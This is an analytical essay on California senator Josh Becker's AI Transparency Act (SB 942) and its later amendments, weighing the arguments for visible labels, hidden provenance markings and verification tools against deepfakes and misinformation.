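# Josh Becker's case for AI content disclosure and detection

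## Who Josh Becker is and what his law requires

Josh Becker is a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, California, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley. He wrote Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), the 2024 law that created the state's AI Transparency Act. The Act requires makers of generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, video or audio resembling its training data) to mark synthetic images, video and audio and to give the public a free tool for checking them. Becker argues that consumers have a right to know what AI has made, and that marking helps against misinformation, fraud and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely show a person saying or doing something). He also argues that voters need this help at election time and that other states tend to follow California. He has made these arguments in press releases, at hearings and news conferences, and in author's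 statements, which a bill's author supplies for a legislative committee's printed analysis.

Becker told the San Mateo Daily Journal that California has to lead on AI rules, partly because "we've got many of the companies here". That closeness to the industry may also explain why he presents his rules as light. In his September 2024 press release, *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, he counted SB 942 among regulations that protect consumers "without stifling innovation".

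His earlier technology law, the Delete Act of 2023, set up a system that lets consumers opt out of having their personal information collected and sold by data brokers, as Palo Alto Online reported in January 2024. The AI Transparency Act takes much the same approach, requiring companies to supply something individuals can choose to use rather than banning the business itself. Becker described the AI bill in this way when he announced it, saying that it would "empower individuals to make choices aligned with their values". In December 2026 he proposed a quite different kind of bill, which his office presented on a video page dated 4 December, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the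 legislative session, and that it would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to AI systems that build more capable successors.

### The duties in SB 942

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September 2024. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), applies to a "covered provider", which it defines as anyone who makes a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. Visitors and users outside California count toward the million. A 2026 amendment, SB 1000, has since removed this threshold. A covered provider must offer an optional visible label, include a hidden marking and give the public a checking tool.

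The visible label, which the statute calls a "manifest disclosure", is a notice that people can see or hear stating that the content is AI-generated. The provider must offer users this label for any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters, but the user decides whether to include it. The label must be clear, conspicuous, understandable to a reasonable person, and as hard to remove as is technically feasible.

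With the hidden marking, or "latent disclosure", the user has no such choice. The provider must put into the content information that people do not perceive but software can read, and that information must include:

- the name of the provider;
- the name and version number of the AI system;
- the time and date of the content's creation or alteration;
- a unique identifier.

The marking must convey the four items, as far as is "technically feasible and reasonable", either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The provider's own checking tool must be able to detect the marking, which must also be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards". As far as is technically feasible, it must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". The strength of the duty therefore depends a good deal on the state of the technology.

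Provenance data is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone has changed it. The two main ways to carry it are metadata attached to the file and a watermark built into the content itself, for example as tiny changes to an image's pixels. C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches the data to media files and adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect later tampering. Attached data can hold more detail, but a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. SB 942's definition of provenance data covers both methods, and the law lets the provider choose.

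The checking tool is free and public, and it tests whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link to one. The tool must report any provenance data it finds about the system that made the content, but it must not reveal data that could identify a person. It must also support an application programming interface, which lets other companies' software run the check without going through the provider's website. The provider may keep an uploaded file only as long as compliance requires. The law does not require the tool to recognise AI content in general, such as a picture from another company's system, although SB 942 called it an "AI detection tool".

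The Act's requirements do not cover text, although its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text. If a chatbot writes a false news story, its provider has no duty to mark it. Becker's early drafts did cover text and made the visible label compulsory, but the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024) show that amendments removed both provisions. The Act as signed also exempted services that offer only video games, television, films or similar experiences that their users did not create.

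A provider that breaks these rules is liable for a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. A company that offered no checking tool for thirty days would owe $150,000. The Act does not specify whether a thousand unmarked images in one day count as one violation or a thousand, which would matter far more to a large company than the $5,000 figure. Only the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that the Act gives no private right of action, so a person harmed by an unmarked deepfake cannot sue under it.

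SB 942 also covered AI systems that providers licensed to others. The provider had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function working, and had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee had disabled it.

### How the law grew, 2024 to 2028

All these duties fell on the makers of AI systems and their licensees. A marking could be intact when a file left the image generator, then be lost on the first website that processed the file. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the Act to businesses that handle the content later. LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists Becker as one of the bill's sponsors, with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rick Chavez Zbur.

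AB 853 applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. They will have to check the content they distribute for provenance data and show users whether there is any, and they may not knowingly remove it. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to mark its output. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders will have to embed a hidden marking by default in what their new devices capture. This last requirement covers recordings of real events rather than AI output, so that a genuine photograph can carry evidence of its origin.

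The main dates are these:

- 17 January 2024: Becker introduced SB 942, according to the bill header in LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024).
- 19 September 2024: Newsom signed it, with duties to begin on 1 January 2026.
- 13 October 2025: Newsom signed AB 853, which moved that start to 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2026: the duties of AI providers began, on the same day as related European Union rules.
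- 30 September 2026: SB 1000 became law and took effect at once, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) records. Among other changes it ended the duty to offer a visible label.
- 1 January 2027: the duties of large online platforms and of model-hosting websites begin.
- 1 January 2028: the duties of device makers begin, for devices they first produce for sale in the state from that day on.

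Two of Becker's press releases are misleading or wrong about when the law took effect. The 2024 release ends with the statement that SB 942 "goes into effect on January 1, 2025", although it also puts the start of the labelling duty in 2026. The note to the code section in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) explains that the statute was "effective" on 1 January 2025, when it formally entered the code, and "operative" a year later, when companies would have had to comply. The release was therefore technically right, but misleading to anyone who wanted to know when the marking would start. Becker's August 2026 release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is wrong by a day, since AB 853 sets the date at 2 August. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026)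 gives the correct date.

### A worked example: a fake picture of a candidate

Suppose someone asks a popular image generator for a photograph of a mayoral candidate pocketing an envelope of cash. The company behind the generator is a covered provider, so under SB 942 as signed, it must offer to put a visible label on the picture. The user can decline the label, as a forger would. But the company must embed a hidden marking whether or not the user wants it, giving the company's name, the system and its version, the time and an identifier. The marking doesn't identify the person who typed the request or record that the scene never took place. A harmless campaign poster from the same generator would carry the same kind of information.

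Some forgeries never get a marking. The forger could use a system with fewer than a million monthly users, which the 2024 threshold exempted, or run a model at home after removing the code that adds the marking. It was also unclear whether a real photograph of the candidate needed a hidden marking if AI had added the envelope. SB 942 applied the visible label and the checking tool to content that a system "created or altered", but its hidden-marking duty referred to content "created by" the system. SB 1000 extended that duty to altered content, except for minor edits such as cropping.

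Next, the forger has the file but has not yet posted it. The information is easiest to lose at this point. A screenshot removes attached metadata, and a forger who suspects a watermark can try to damage it by editing or compressing the picture. The company has to make removal as difficult as is technically feasible, but SB 942 and AB 853 put no duty on the forger and do not penalise a private user for removing a marking.

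The forger then posts the picture on a social network. Before 1 January 2027 the network has no duties under the Act, even if its software discards metadata when it shrinks an image. From that date a large network must check the file for provenance data. If the data reliably indicate that an AI system made the picture or substantially altered it, the network must tell users so and name the system where the data allow. It must also let users inspect the rest of the provenance data and, to the extent technically feasible, must not knowingly strip the data out. But it has to look only for data that follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, so it could overlook a watermark that only the generator's maker can read. The Act also exempts smaller networks and direct messaging services that don't let a user send content to more than 100 people at once, though a rumour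 about a local candidate can spread widely through small group chats.

Finally, a voter sees the picture and doubts it. On a large network after January 2027, the voter may be able to see the provenance information with a click. Anywhere else, the voter has to copy the link or save the file and take it to a checking tool, and saving the file may also remove the marking. Wicks addressed that problem in a further bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), which would forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from files that users download.

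The voter also has to know which provider's tool to use, because each tool only has to detect content from that provider's own system, and the picture doesn't show which system made it. An early draft of SB 942 would have created a public registry on a state website with a link to every provider's tool, but an amendment removed it. The remaining hope is that shared tools will fill this gap. Becker told KQED, for its report *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law*, that anyone could put a file into a content verifier such as C2PA's and find out whether it was AI-generated.

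If the marking is still there and the verifier can read it, the voter learns that the picture was made by AI and which system made it. If the verifier finds nothing, the voter learns very little, because the picture could be a genuine photograph from an ordinary camera, a fake from a system that doesn't mark its output, or a fake that lost its marking.

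## The argument for SB 942 in 2024: a right to know, deepfakes and misinformation

Becker set out his case on 12 January 2024, five days before he introduced the bill. In a statement that Redwood City Pulse reported, he called it crucial for consumers to have a "right to know" when AI has made a product. Conversations with experts had also made him worry that people could use AI images, audio and video for "spreading political misinformation and creating deepfakes". His office reused these sentences in press releases that May and June.

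In his author's statement of April 2024, printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Becker listed four problems that AI brings, "misinformation, manipulation, bias, and ownership of generated content", and then concentrated on deepfakes. He wrote that deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages were already "serious threats". He argued that as AI content became impossible to tell from real content, companies had to take responsibility for labelling it and for building tools to identify it, so that people could trust AI and make informed decisions. He didn't mention a right to know. He also didn't return to bias or ownership, and labelling does little for either, since a label doesn't show whose work a system learned from.

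Becker ran two arguments together here. They reach the same conclusion, that AI companies should label what their systems make and give the public a way to check it, but from different premises. The right-to-know argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI now makes many of the things that people see, hear and use.
2. Its output is becoming too realistic for people to recognise unaided.
3. People are entitled to know whether AI made something, so that they can make choices "aligned with their values".
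4. The companies behind the systems should take responsibility for telling them.

The argument from harm goes like this:

1. Generative AI can produce convincing fakes.
2. Deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages are already doing damage.
3. The damage comes from people taking fakes for real.
4. Labels and checking tools would make that happen less often.

Becker stated only the first two premises of the argument from harm. Critics attacked the other two, which he had left implicit.

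### What each argument would justify alone

A right to know applies whether or not anyone comes to harm. It covers the fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, one of the examples that opened Redwood City Pulse's report. It also covers an illustration that deceives nobody, if a buyer would rather pay a human artist. But Becker asserted this right without saying where it came from. He spoke of consumers and products, as if AI origin were like an ingredient on a food packet, though his bill mostly covered material that people scroll past without buying. His September release dropped that language and didn't mention a right. In it, he said it was "crucial that individuals know whether or not content was created by AI".

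A right to know would, on its own, support a broad law. The right belongs to the viewer, so the person who made the picture shouldn't be able to waive it. The label would have to be visible and cover text and the output of companies of any size. Resistance to tampering would matter less, because most AI content comes from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Becker's March 2024 draft came fairly close to this. The law as signed lets the creator decline the visible label and leaves the viewer to check.

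The argument from harm supports a narrower, stricter rule. A harmless AI-generated landscape would need no marking, but a fake of a real person would need a mark that a determined forger couldn't remove, and the forger would have duties too. As the Senate committee's staff pointed out, the European Union's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did, and also requires AI providers to mark their output. SB 942 includes only the requirement on providers.

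### Whether disclosure fits the abuses

Becker said little about particular cases. At the hearing of 18 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he mentioned deepfakes in popular culture, election manipulation and scam calls that mimic a loved one's voice, but told members he wouldn't "talk at length" about them. He called the bill "a first step" and said it was in line with the EU's AI Act.

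Committee staff supplied most of the evidence. In the privacy committee's analysis for that hearing, they wrote that between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents had received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Nobody knew how many had stayed home as a result. Staff also wrote that fake audio had "influenced an election" in Slovakia in 2023, but the news report they quoted shows only that recordings of a candidate apparently boasting of vote-rigging spread widely and that he then lost. The political cases therefore showed that such fakes were circulating, but not whether they had changed a result. The evidence on pornography was firmer. In one Southern California school district, sixteen eighth-graders were the victims of fake images that circulated among students.

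Alan Kyle, a technology policy specialist, argued in Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder* that the bill wouldn't have helped in such cases. A voter who answers a robocall can't easily record it and upload it to a checking tool. The caller would decline the optional label, and someone listening on the phone can't see data attached to an audio file. Kyle said the same of an employee in Hong Kong who transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI fakes. He also argued that checking whether nude pictures of classmates are authentic doesn't address the harm that fake ones do.

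That last objection is the strongest, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone mistaking the fake for the real thing. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it's fake. Kyle accepted that a hidden marking might help find the culprit when there was no other evidence, but the marking identifies the AI system, not its user, so investigators would still need the company's help. Disclosure helps least against deepfake pornography, which Becker's author's statement listed first among the serious threats.

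Kyle's objection about the robocall is weaker. Voters couldn't have checked the call as it came in, but a reporter or election official with a recording could have tried later, and could have warned others if the marking had survived the phone line. In an analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff imagined a similar check, in which someone uploads a video of Biden telling people not to vote and learns that AI made it. The staff were cautious, writing "in theory" twice in the same paragraph. As Kyle noted, the authorities caught the man behind the robocall, who faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, well before SB 942 required any marking.

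### Whether markings and tools are reliable

TechNet, a technology trade association, led the opposition with NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. In TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), the coalition agreed with the bill's aim but called its requirements "technically infeasible". It said that some watermarks didn't survive cropping, resizing or a screenshot, and that no program could watermark text. It also said that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had put false marks on images. The coalition wanted California to rely on plain disclosure until the federal standards that President Biden had ordered in 2023 were ready.

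Some of the coalition's objections were misplaced. It objected to having to detect content from other companies' AI tools, which no version of SB 942 required. Its complaint about platforms applied more to AB 3211, a rival bill that year by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, which would have made social media companies label what users posted. The claim that the requirements were infeasible was also hard to reconcile with the industry's earlier promises. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would develop watermarks or provenance data for AI audio and images, along with tools for checking whether their own systems had made something. SB 942 came to require something close to this, although a promise to develop a technology is easier to keep than a legal duty with daily penalties. The argument for waiting became weaker in January 2025,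 when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

The coalition's technical claims have held up better. In *UnMarker*, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner (2025) tested one removal method against seven image watermarking schemes, without access to the detectors or knowledge of the scheme used. The method cut the detection rate to 43 per cent even for the most resistant scheme. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Andreas Müller, Denis Lukovnikov, Jonas Thietke and colleagues (2025) needed only a single marked image to make a real photograph carry the same watermark, even with a family of watermarks known for its robustness. These were specialists working on published methods, and most people who post a fake picture have neither their skills nor a reason to try. The results also don't apply directly to C2PA's signed data, which are easier to lose than a watermark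 but hard to forge without a signing key. Still, a legislator who assumed in 2024 that watermarks would soon become tamper-proof would have been wrong.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, supported labels but opposed the detection tools and the proposed state registry of them. It argued that disclosure would bring "a modicum of accuracy" to public debate without banning or removing anything. But it told the Senate committee that detection tools were too flawed for the state to endorse, and that doing so was "misguided and inappropriate". One large detector had judged sections of the United States Constitution highly likely to be AI-written, and Oakland Privacy expected such tools to accuse people writing in a second language more often than others.

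The Assembly privacy committee's staff answered this objection well, pointing out that the detectors Oakland Privacy described guess from the style of a text, whereas SB 942 only required a company to recognise its own system's output. A company knows how it marked its output, and an online service can also keep a record of everything it has made and compare an uploaded file with that record.

But the same limit means that no tool has to recognise another company's output. Kyle pointed out that a user would have to try one company's tool after another "until they get a hit" or give up, and asked whether that meant 5 websites, or 15, or 50. The article's figure of at least 1,500 AI startups overstates the problem, because the law then covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Tom Kemp, a technology policy expert who helped to draft the bill, offered a partial solution in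 Becker's September release. Because each tool must accept queries from other companies' software, Kemp expected "an ecosystem of tools" to develop around them. One website could then send a file to every company's tool at once, though the law doesn't require anyone to build such a site.

### Becker's reply

In the April analysis, Becker accepted that people had found weaknesses in existing detectors and watermarks, but didn't think this a good enough reason "to abandon transparency efforts". Watermarking wouldn't prevent every abuse, he wrote, but it would provide "a measure of protection against harm". He added that the bill recognised the need to keep adapting the safeguards as adversaries found new methods.

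This is a fair reply to the objection that forgers can remove a marking. If they do, the viewer is no worse off than without the law, as long as the viewer doesn't take a missing marking as proof that a picture is real. Plenty of misleading content also has no determined forger behind it. Someone makes a picture as a joke, and other people share it without saying so. None of them has a motive to remove the marking, so it may well survive unless it is lost by accident.

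People who fabricate political messages have far more reason to remove a marking than people who use AI openly. Partial protection therefore does a lot for the right to know, because it covers a large amount of ordinary content, but it does much less to defend against the threats that Becker named.

His reply also doesn't address forged markings, which TechNet had called "more concerning" than removal. A false AI marking on a genuine photograph leaves the viewer worse off than no marking. The Senate committee's staff had warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. A politician caught on camera could cite a forged marking as evidence that the footage is fake, and the forgery would be more useful if the public trusted markings more.

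Within two months of the promise to keep adapting the safeguards, the bill lost the main provision supporting it. The March draft required the state Department of Technology to review the labelling rules at least every two years and recommend changes, but Becker accepted amendments in June that removed this duty. The bill kept its test of technical feasibility, but no public body is responsible for determining what is currently feasible.

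### What Becker gave up

The dated versions of the bill that CalMatters collects show how far it moved between March and August:

| Version (2024) | Visible label | Text | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Compulsory | Covered | State registry of checking tools; review every two years |
| 16 May | Compulsory | Covered | No registry |
| 20 June | Optional | No longer named, but "other digital content" might include it | No two-yearly review |
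| 3 July | Optional | Still unclear | City attorneys and county counsels may sue, as well as the attorney general |
| 19 August | Optional | Excluded | Start delayed to 2026; no need to show which parts of a file AI made |
| 23 August | Optional | Excluded | Marking must carry its details only where "feasible and reasonable"; exemption for games, television and film |

The Senate Appropriations Committee struck the registry from the bill on 16 May over cost. The Department of Technology had estimated that its work under the bill would cost about $1.6 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. Removing the registry also met part of Oakland Privacy's complaint, since the state would no longer point people to the tools. The group later moved from conditional to full support.

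The industry's strongest objection concerned text, although TechNet overstated it. The spring drafts required a visible notice on AI-written text, not a hidden marking. But they also required the checking tool to recognise text, which is hard to do reliably when the text carries no mark. Becker dropped text from the bill, which weakened both of his arguments, because people read AI-written text every day and a news story can spread false information without a picture.

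The change to the visible label is odder, because TechNet's coalition had asked for plain disclosure first and watermarks later. The June amendments instead made the visible notice optional and kept the hidden marking compulsory. The privacy committee's staff considered the hidden marking "more important by far". TechNet's representative, Dylan Hoffman, still welcomed the amendments, telling the June hearing that they moved the bill "in the right direction" and praising a "less prescriptive standard". The new text let companies choose their own marking technique and required them only to offer the visible label as an option.

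On 21 May, the day the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, Becker's press office issued *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill*. The release said that the bill required companies to label AI images, video and audio with both visible and imperceptible disclosures. This was broadly right at the time, since the visible label was compulsory. But the release left out text, which the bill still covered, and included audio, which the clause on visible labels didn't name.

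The same sentence appeared on 19 June in *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, a release from Senator Josh Becker's office. It was misleading by then, because the committee had approved the bill with amendments that made the label optional. Becker had accepted those amendments at the hearing, and when he listed the bill's requirements for members there, he mentioned hidden markings but not visible ones. The sentence still matched the published bill, since the amended text didn't appear until 20 June. The September release correctly described the label as optional.

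The last amendments, in August, added the feasibility standard TechNet had asked for and a year's delay. The Assembly's analysis of the 23 August version still listed TechNet's position as "oppose unless amended", in a passage that staff had reused from their analysis of the previous version. By 28 August, the Senate's analysis listed no opposition. The Assembly passed the bill that day by 73 votes to 0, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 35 to 2.

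Becker could therefore say in his September release that SB 942 "has no opposition", which was true of the organisations on record. Kyle remained unpersuaded. At a hearing on 2 July, Kemp had quoted an unnamed critic saying that the amendments "fixed the biggest issues". Kyle, who had written this in a LinkedIn comment, recognised the quote and edited the comment to add that the bill "still has many, many issues".

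## Why Becker dropped the visible label in 2026

The 2024 amendments had left the visible label as an option that users could decline. Two years later Becker removed the option. He introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026, hoping to amend the AI Transparency Act before its first duties began on 2 August. An urgency clause would bring the bill into force as soon as the governor signed it, but it also meant that each house had to pass the bill by two-thirds. The bill history from CalMatters (2026) lists a Senate vote of 33 to 1 in May, an Assembly vote of 72 to 0 on 25 August, and a final Senate vote of 40 to 0 two days later. But Becker was still amending the bill on 21 August, and Newsom didn't sign it until 30 September, after those duties had begun.

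Large AI companies had to offer the label for almost two months while Becker, who wrote the requirement, was trying to repeal it. To cover this period, SB 1000 ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the amended Act allows, such as failing to offer the label.

### What SB 1000 changed

AI companies no longer have to offer a visible label, though they still may. The Act also no longer has a threshold of a million monthly users, so it covers anyone who makes a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. On paper, a forger can no longer avoid the hidden marking by choosing a small company's image generator.

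The hidden marking must now state whether the system created the file or altered it. It must also be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards", as far as is technically feasible. A system that makes only a "minor modification" doesn't have to add a marking. Minor modifications include cropping, resizing, sharpening, changing brightness or colour, converting files and removing background noise. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which supported the 2024 bill, wanted more precise descriptions of these techniques. Because the exemption depends on the technique rather than its effect, it covers cropping a person out of a photograph even if the crop changes what the picture seems to show.

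WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and preserve audiovisual evidence, found another gap. In a letter to Becker on 17 August, it explained that C2PA's signed records are tied to the exact bytes of a file, so cropping a marked picture breaks the record. The editing software can't keep the old record valid, but it can write a new one that links back to it. WITNESS had reviewed records circulating on major platforms and found that breaks with no replacement were among the most common ways of losing provenance data. It asked for a duty to write the replacement, but the final text doesn't include one.

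Becker also softened the rule on licensees. SB 942 required AI companies to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the marking. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are designed to be irrevocable. Under SB 1000, a company that discovers a breach has 72 hours to either end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who gets a notice then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the company must tell the attorney general.

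In June Becker told an Assembly committee he was confident the existing exemptions would protect studios and creators. But according to Morrison Foerster, the enacted version keeps the exemption only for video games and drops it for television, streaming and film.

### From "detection" to "verification"

SB 1000 changed the name of SB 942's "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool". The two names describe different ways of checking a file.

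Detection software guesses whether AI made something from the content itself, such as the wording of an essay or the pixels of an image, so people can try it on a file from any source. Verification software only checks for a record that the maker left and gives no result without one.

In the California Legislature's analysis for the June hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a supporter of the bill, praised the new name for moving the law from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". That overstates the change, since SB 942 had required embedded markings from the start. But the old name was misleading. Someone who puts a picture through an "AI detection tool" and gets no result could easily conclude that AI wasn't involved. If the tool is called a "disclosure verification tool", they would naturally conclude that the file contains no disclosure, which is all the tool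 can establish.

The law also now lets a company meet its duty by sending users to someone else's tool, as long as that tool can read the company's markings. Although the law doesn't require it, several companies could share one tool, which would leave a voter with a suspicious picture fewer websites to try.

### Becker's case against his own label

Becker gave his reasons in an author's statement, which the California Legislature printed in the Senate privacy committee's analysis for a hearing on 13 April. As in 2024, he began with harm and didn't mention a right to know. He wrote that people find it harder and harder to tell AI content from human work, and that this worsens disinformation, harassment and fraud.

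Becker also said that SB 942 no longer accurately described the leading methods, and that some of them were not yet robust enough to withstand file compression, added noise, format conversion or deliberate forgery. He was conceding much of what TechNet's coalition had argued in 2024. But these problems don't explain why he dropped the visible label, since most of the weaknesses he listed affect the hidden markings he kept. A caption printed across a picture survives compression and conversion quite well, and unlike attached data, it also survives a screenshot.

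Becker dropped the label because, he wrote, the original Act had not addressed the risk that visible labels create "a binary signal", leading people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either assumption is justified. This was a large admission from a legislator who had written a labelling law, and whose 2024 press releases had presented visible disclosures as one of the bill's main benefits.

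An invented example shows how the risk works. A social media feed contains 1,000 pictures, 700 from cameras and 300 from AI systems. Of the AI pictures, 280 are harmless and 20 are deliberate fakes. In the first case, labels are optional, and half of the harmless users choose one but no forger does. In the second, every AI picture gets a hidden marking, which the platform displays, and forgers remove it from half of the fakes.

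| | Pictures without a notice | AI-made share of these | Deliberate fakes' share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or markings | 1,000 | 30% | 2.0% |
| Optional visible label | 860 | 19% | 2.3% |
| Compulsory hidden marking that the platform displays | 710 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When honest users apply the optional label to their AI pictures, the remaining unlabelled pictures are less likely than before to come from AI. But forgers leave their pictures unlabelled, so deliberate fakes make up a slightly larger share of this smaller group. A viewer who trusts unlabelled pictures more is therefore making a mistake that benefits forgers.

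A compulsory marking does better in this example because forgers have to defeat it rather than just decline it. However, if 15 or more of the 20 fakes lost their marking, pictures without a notice would again be riskier than the average picture was before any were marked. Becker's objection is strong against SB 942's optional label, but it also applies, with less force, to the system he kept.

People may also wrongly conclude that labelled content is suspect, and Disability Rights California gave the June committee a good example. Some people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. The words are their own, but a marking could make listeners treat them as synthetic and could also reveal that the speaker has a disability. Becker resisted a full exemption because he feared that bad actors would use it. The final law exempts systems designed mainly as assistive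 technology until 2029. Companies that falsely claim this status face a penalty of $50,000 per violation. After the exemption ends, the marking must identify such a system as assistive technology. That may stop people from dismissing the speech as fake, but it makes the disability more obvious.

Becker next argued that platforms might never read developers' markings or pass the information on to users. AB 853 requires large platforms to read provenance data only if the data follow widely adopted standards, and he wrote that SB 942 did not require developers to use such standards. This slightly understated SB 942, which did require hidden markings to be consistent with "widely accepted industry standards". But a company could arguably have met that requirement with a watermark that only its own software could read. The word "interoperable" in SB 1000 makes this harder. A small mismatch remains.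 Developers must follow "widely recognized industry standards", while platforms need to look only for data that follow specifications from an established standards-setting body, so a developer could comply by using a method that platforms don't have to read.

Finally, Becker justified removing the user threshold by arguing that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model. This is persuasive for a company that trains its own model, and the option of using someone else's checking tool lowers the cost further. It is less persuasive for the people the committee's staff had in mind, who download an open-source system and modify it. They may have spent almost nothing on development, so even a cheap duty could be a large part of their costs. The wider definition may also affect websites that host AI models, which have their own duties under AB 853. The blog post *sb 1000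 everyone is a covered provider now* predicts that their lawyers will filter uploads, block users in some places or demand written assurances from developers rather than assess each model carefully.

The bill's legislative findings give a different reason for distrusting visible labels and don't mention the binary signal. They state that "conflicting manifest and latent provenance information" damages trust in both the provenance data and the people the content depicts. Such a conflict could arise if someone printed "AI-generated" across a real photograph whose hidden data identified the camera. SB 1000 removes an official label that forgers might have copied, but anyone can still print those words on a photograph.

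Becker said very little about this in public. When he presented SB 1000 to the Assembly committee on 16 June, he said that the technology had "evolved rapidly" and that the bill would push industry towards disclosures that large platforms could read, according to the CalMatters transcript. He didn't mention the visible label, and no member asked about it. His August press release described the bill as improving interoperability and dealing with "implementation challenges". It did not mention that the bill abolished the visible label, the only disclosure that people could see for themselves.

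### The argument over visible labels

A company called ForensicVB argued against labels in a letter that the Senate committee's staff quoted at length. It warned that an "AI-generated" label, whether true or false, could delay investigations into child sexual abuse material. The company said offenders on the dark web were already putting such labels on images of real abuse, hoping police would turn to other cases first. It wrote only that this "has been reported" and gave no source.

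Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't support SB 1000 very well. The offenders were adding false labels themselves, and they can go on doing so. Investigators shouldn't rely on a caption that anyone can type. A better argument would be that official labels teach people to believe labels in general, which makes false ones more effective. Hidden markings are harder to fake than captions, but they can also mislead people. Assembly committee staff described a simple trick in which someone feeds a real photograph into an AI system and gets it back unchanged except for a genuine watermark, which makes the real picture look fake. SB 1000 helps a little by requiring the marking to distinguish creation from alteration, and by not requiring one for minor edits.

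CITED wanted to keep visible labels, though it supported much of the rest of the bill. It told both committees that these labels are still "the most accessible way" for a consumer to find out quickly where content comes from. It thought their usefulness outweighed the risk of misleading the public "in the vast majority of use cases", and pointed out that Washington State had just adopted a law modelled on California's, including visible labels.

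CITED was right about speed, since a viewer can read a label in a second without knowing that a checking tool exists. But its argument fits a compulsory label better than the optional one Becker removed, because an optional label appears mainly on content from people who are happy to admit using AI.

The industry group TechNet, which had led the opposition in 2024, now supported the bill if Becker would make further changes. It welcomed his choice of hidden markings over "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". It is hard to see why offering users an optional caption was unfeasible, especially since TechNet had once asked for plain disclosure itself. A lobbyist for Google and Adobe also spoke for the bill in June, urging the committee to get it to the governor before the original Act took effect and caused "confusion".

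WITNESS argued that if licensees could remove markings without consequence, viewers would see some AI content clearly marked and similar content unmarked. They would learn that markings aren't reliable and stop trusting them altogether. Becker feared instead that people would trust unlabeled content too much. Both problems come from incomplete coverage, which removing the visible label doesn't fix.

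### A right to know, or a right to check

After SB 1000, the AI company has to put information about origin in the file, but nobody has to show it to the viewer until the platform duties begin in January 2027. Whether this still respects the right to know that Becker claimed for consumers in 2024 depends on what that right includes. His law has moved away from the model of packaged food, where the producer has to print the ingredients on the packet, and towards that of public records, which people have a right to see but have to look up themselves.

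The second model suits someone who already has a question, such as a buyer checking who owns a house. Nothing prompts a person scrolling past a convincing picture to check it. If people can no longer recognise AI content unaided, as Becker argues, they won't know which files to check, and the better the fake is, the less likely they are to look. Most viewers will depend on journalists and officials to check for them.

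Becker has a good answer, although he didn't put it this way. The compulsory label had already been dropped in June 2024, so SB 1000 removed much less than it seems to. From January 2027, large platforms will have to present what they find in the hidden marking "clearly and conspicuously". Viewers on those platforms should get a notice even if they suspect nothing, and the person who made the picture can avoid it only by removing the marking. That serves the right to know better than the optional label did. The notice would also rest on data that software can check, rather than on words that anyone could have typed.

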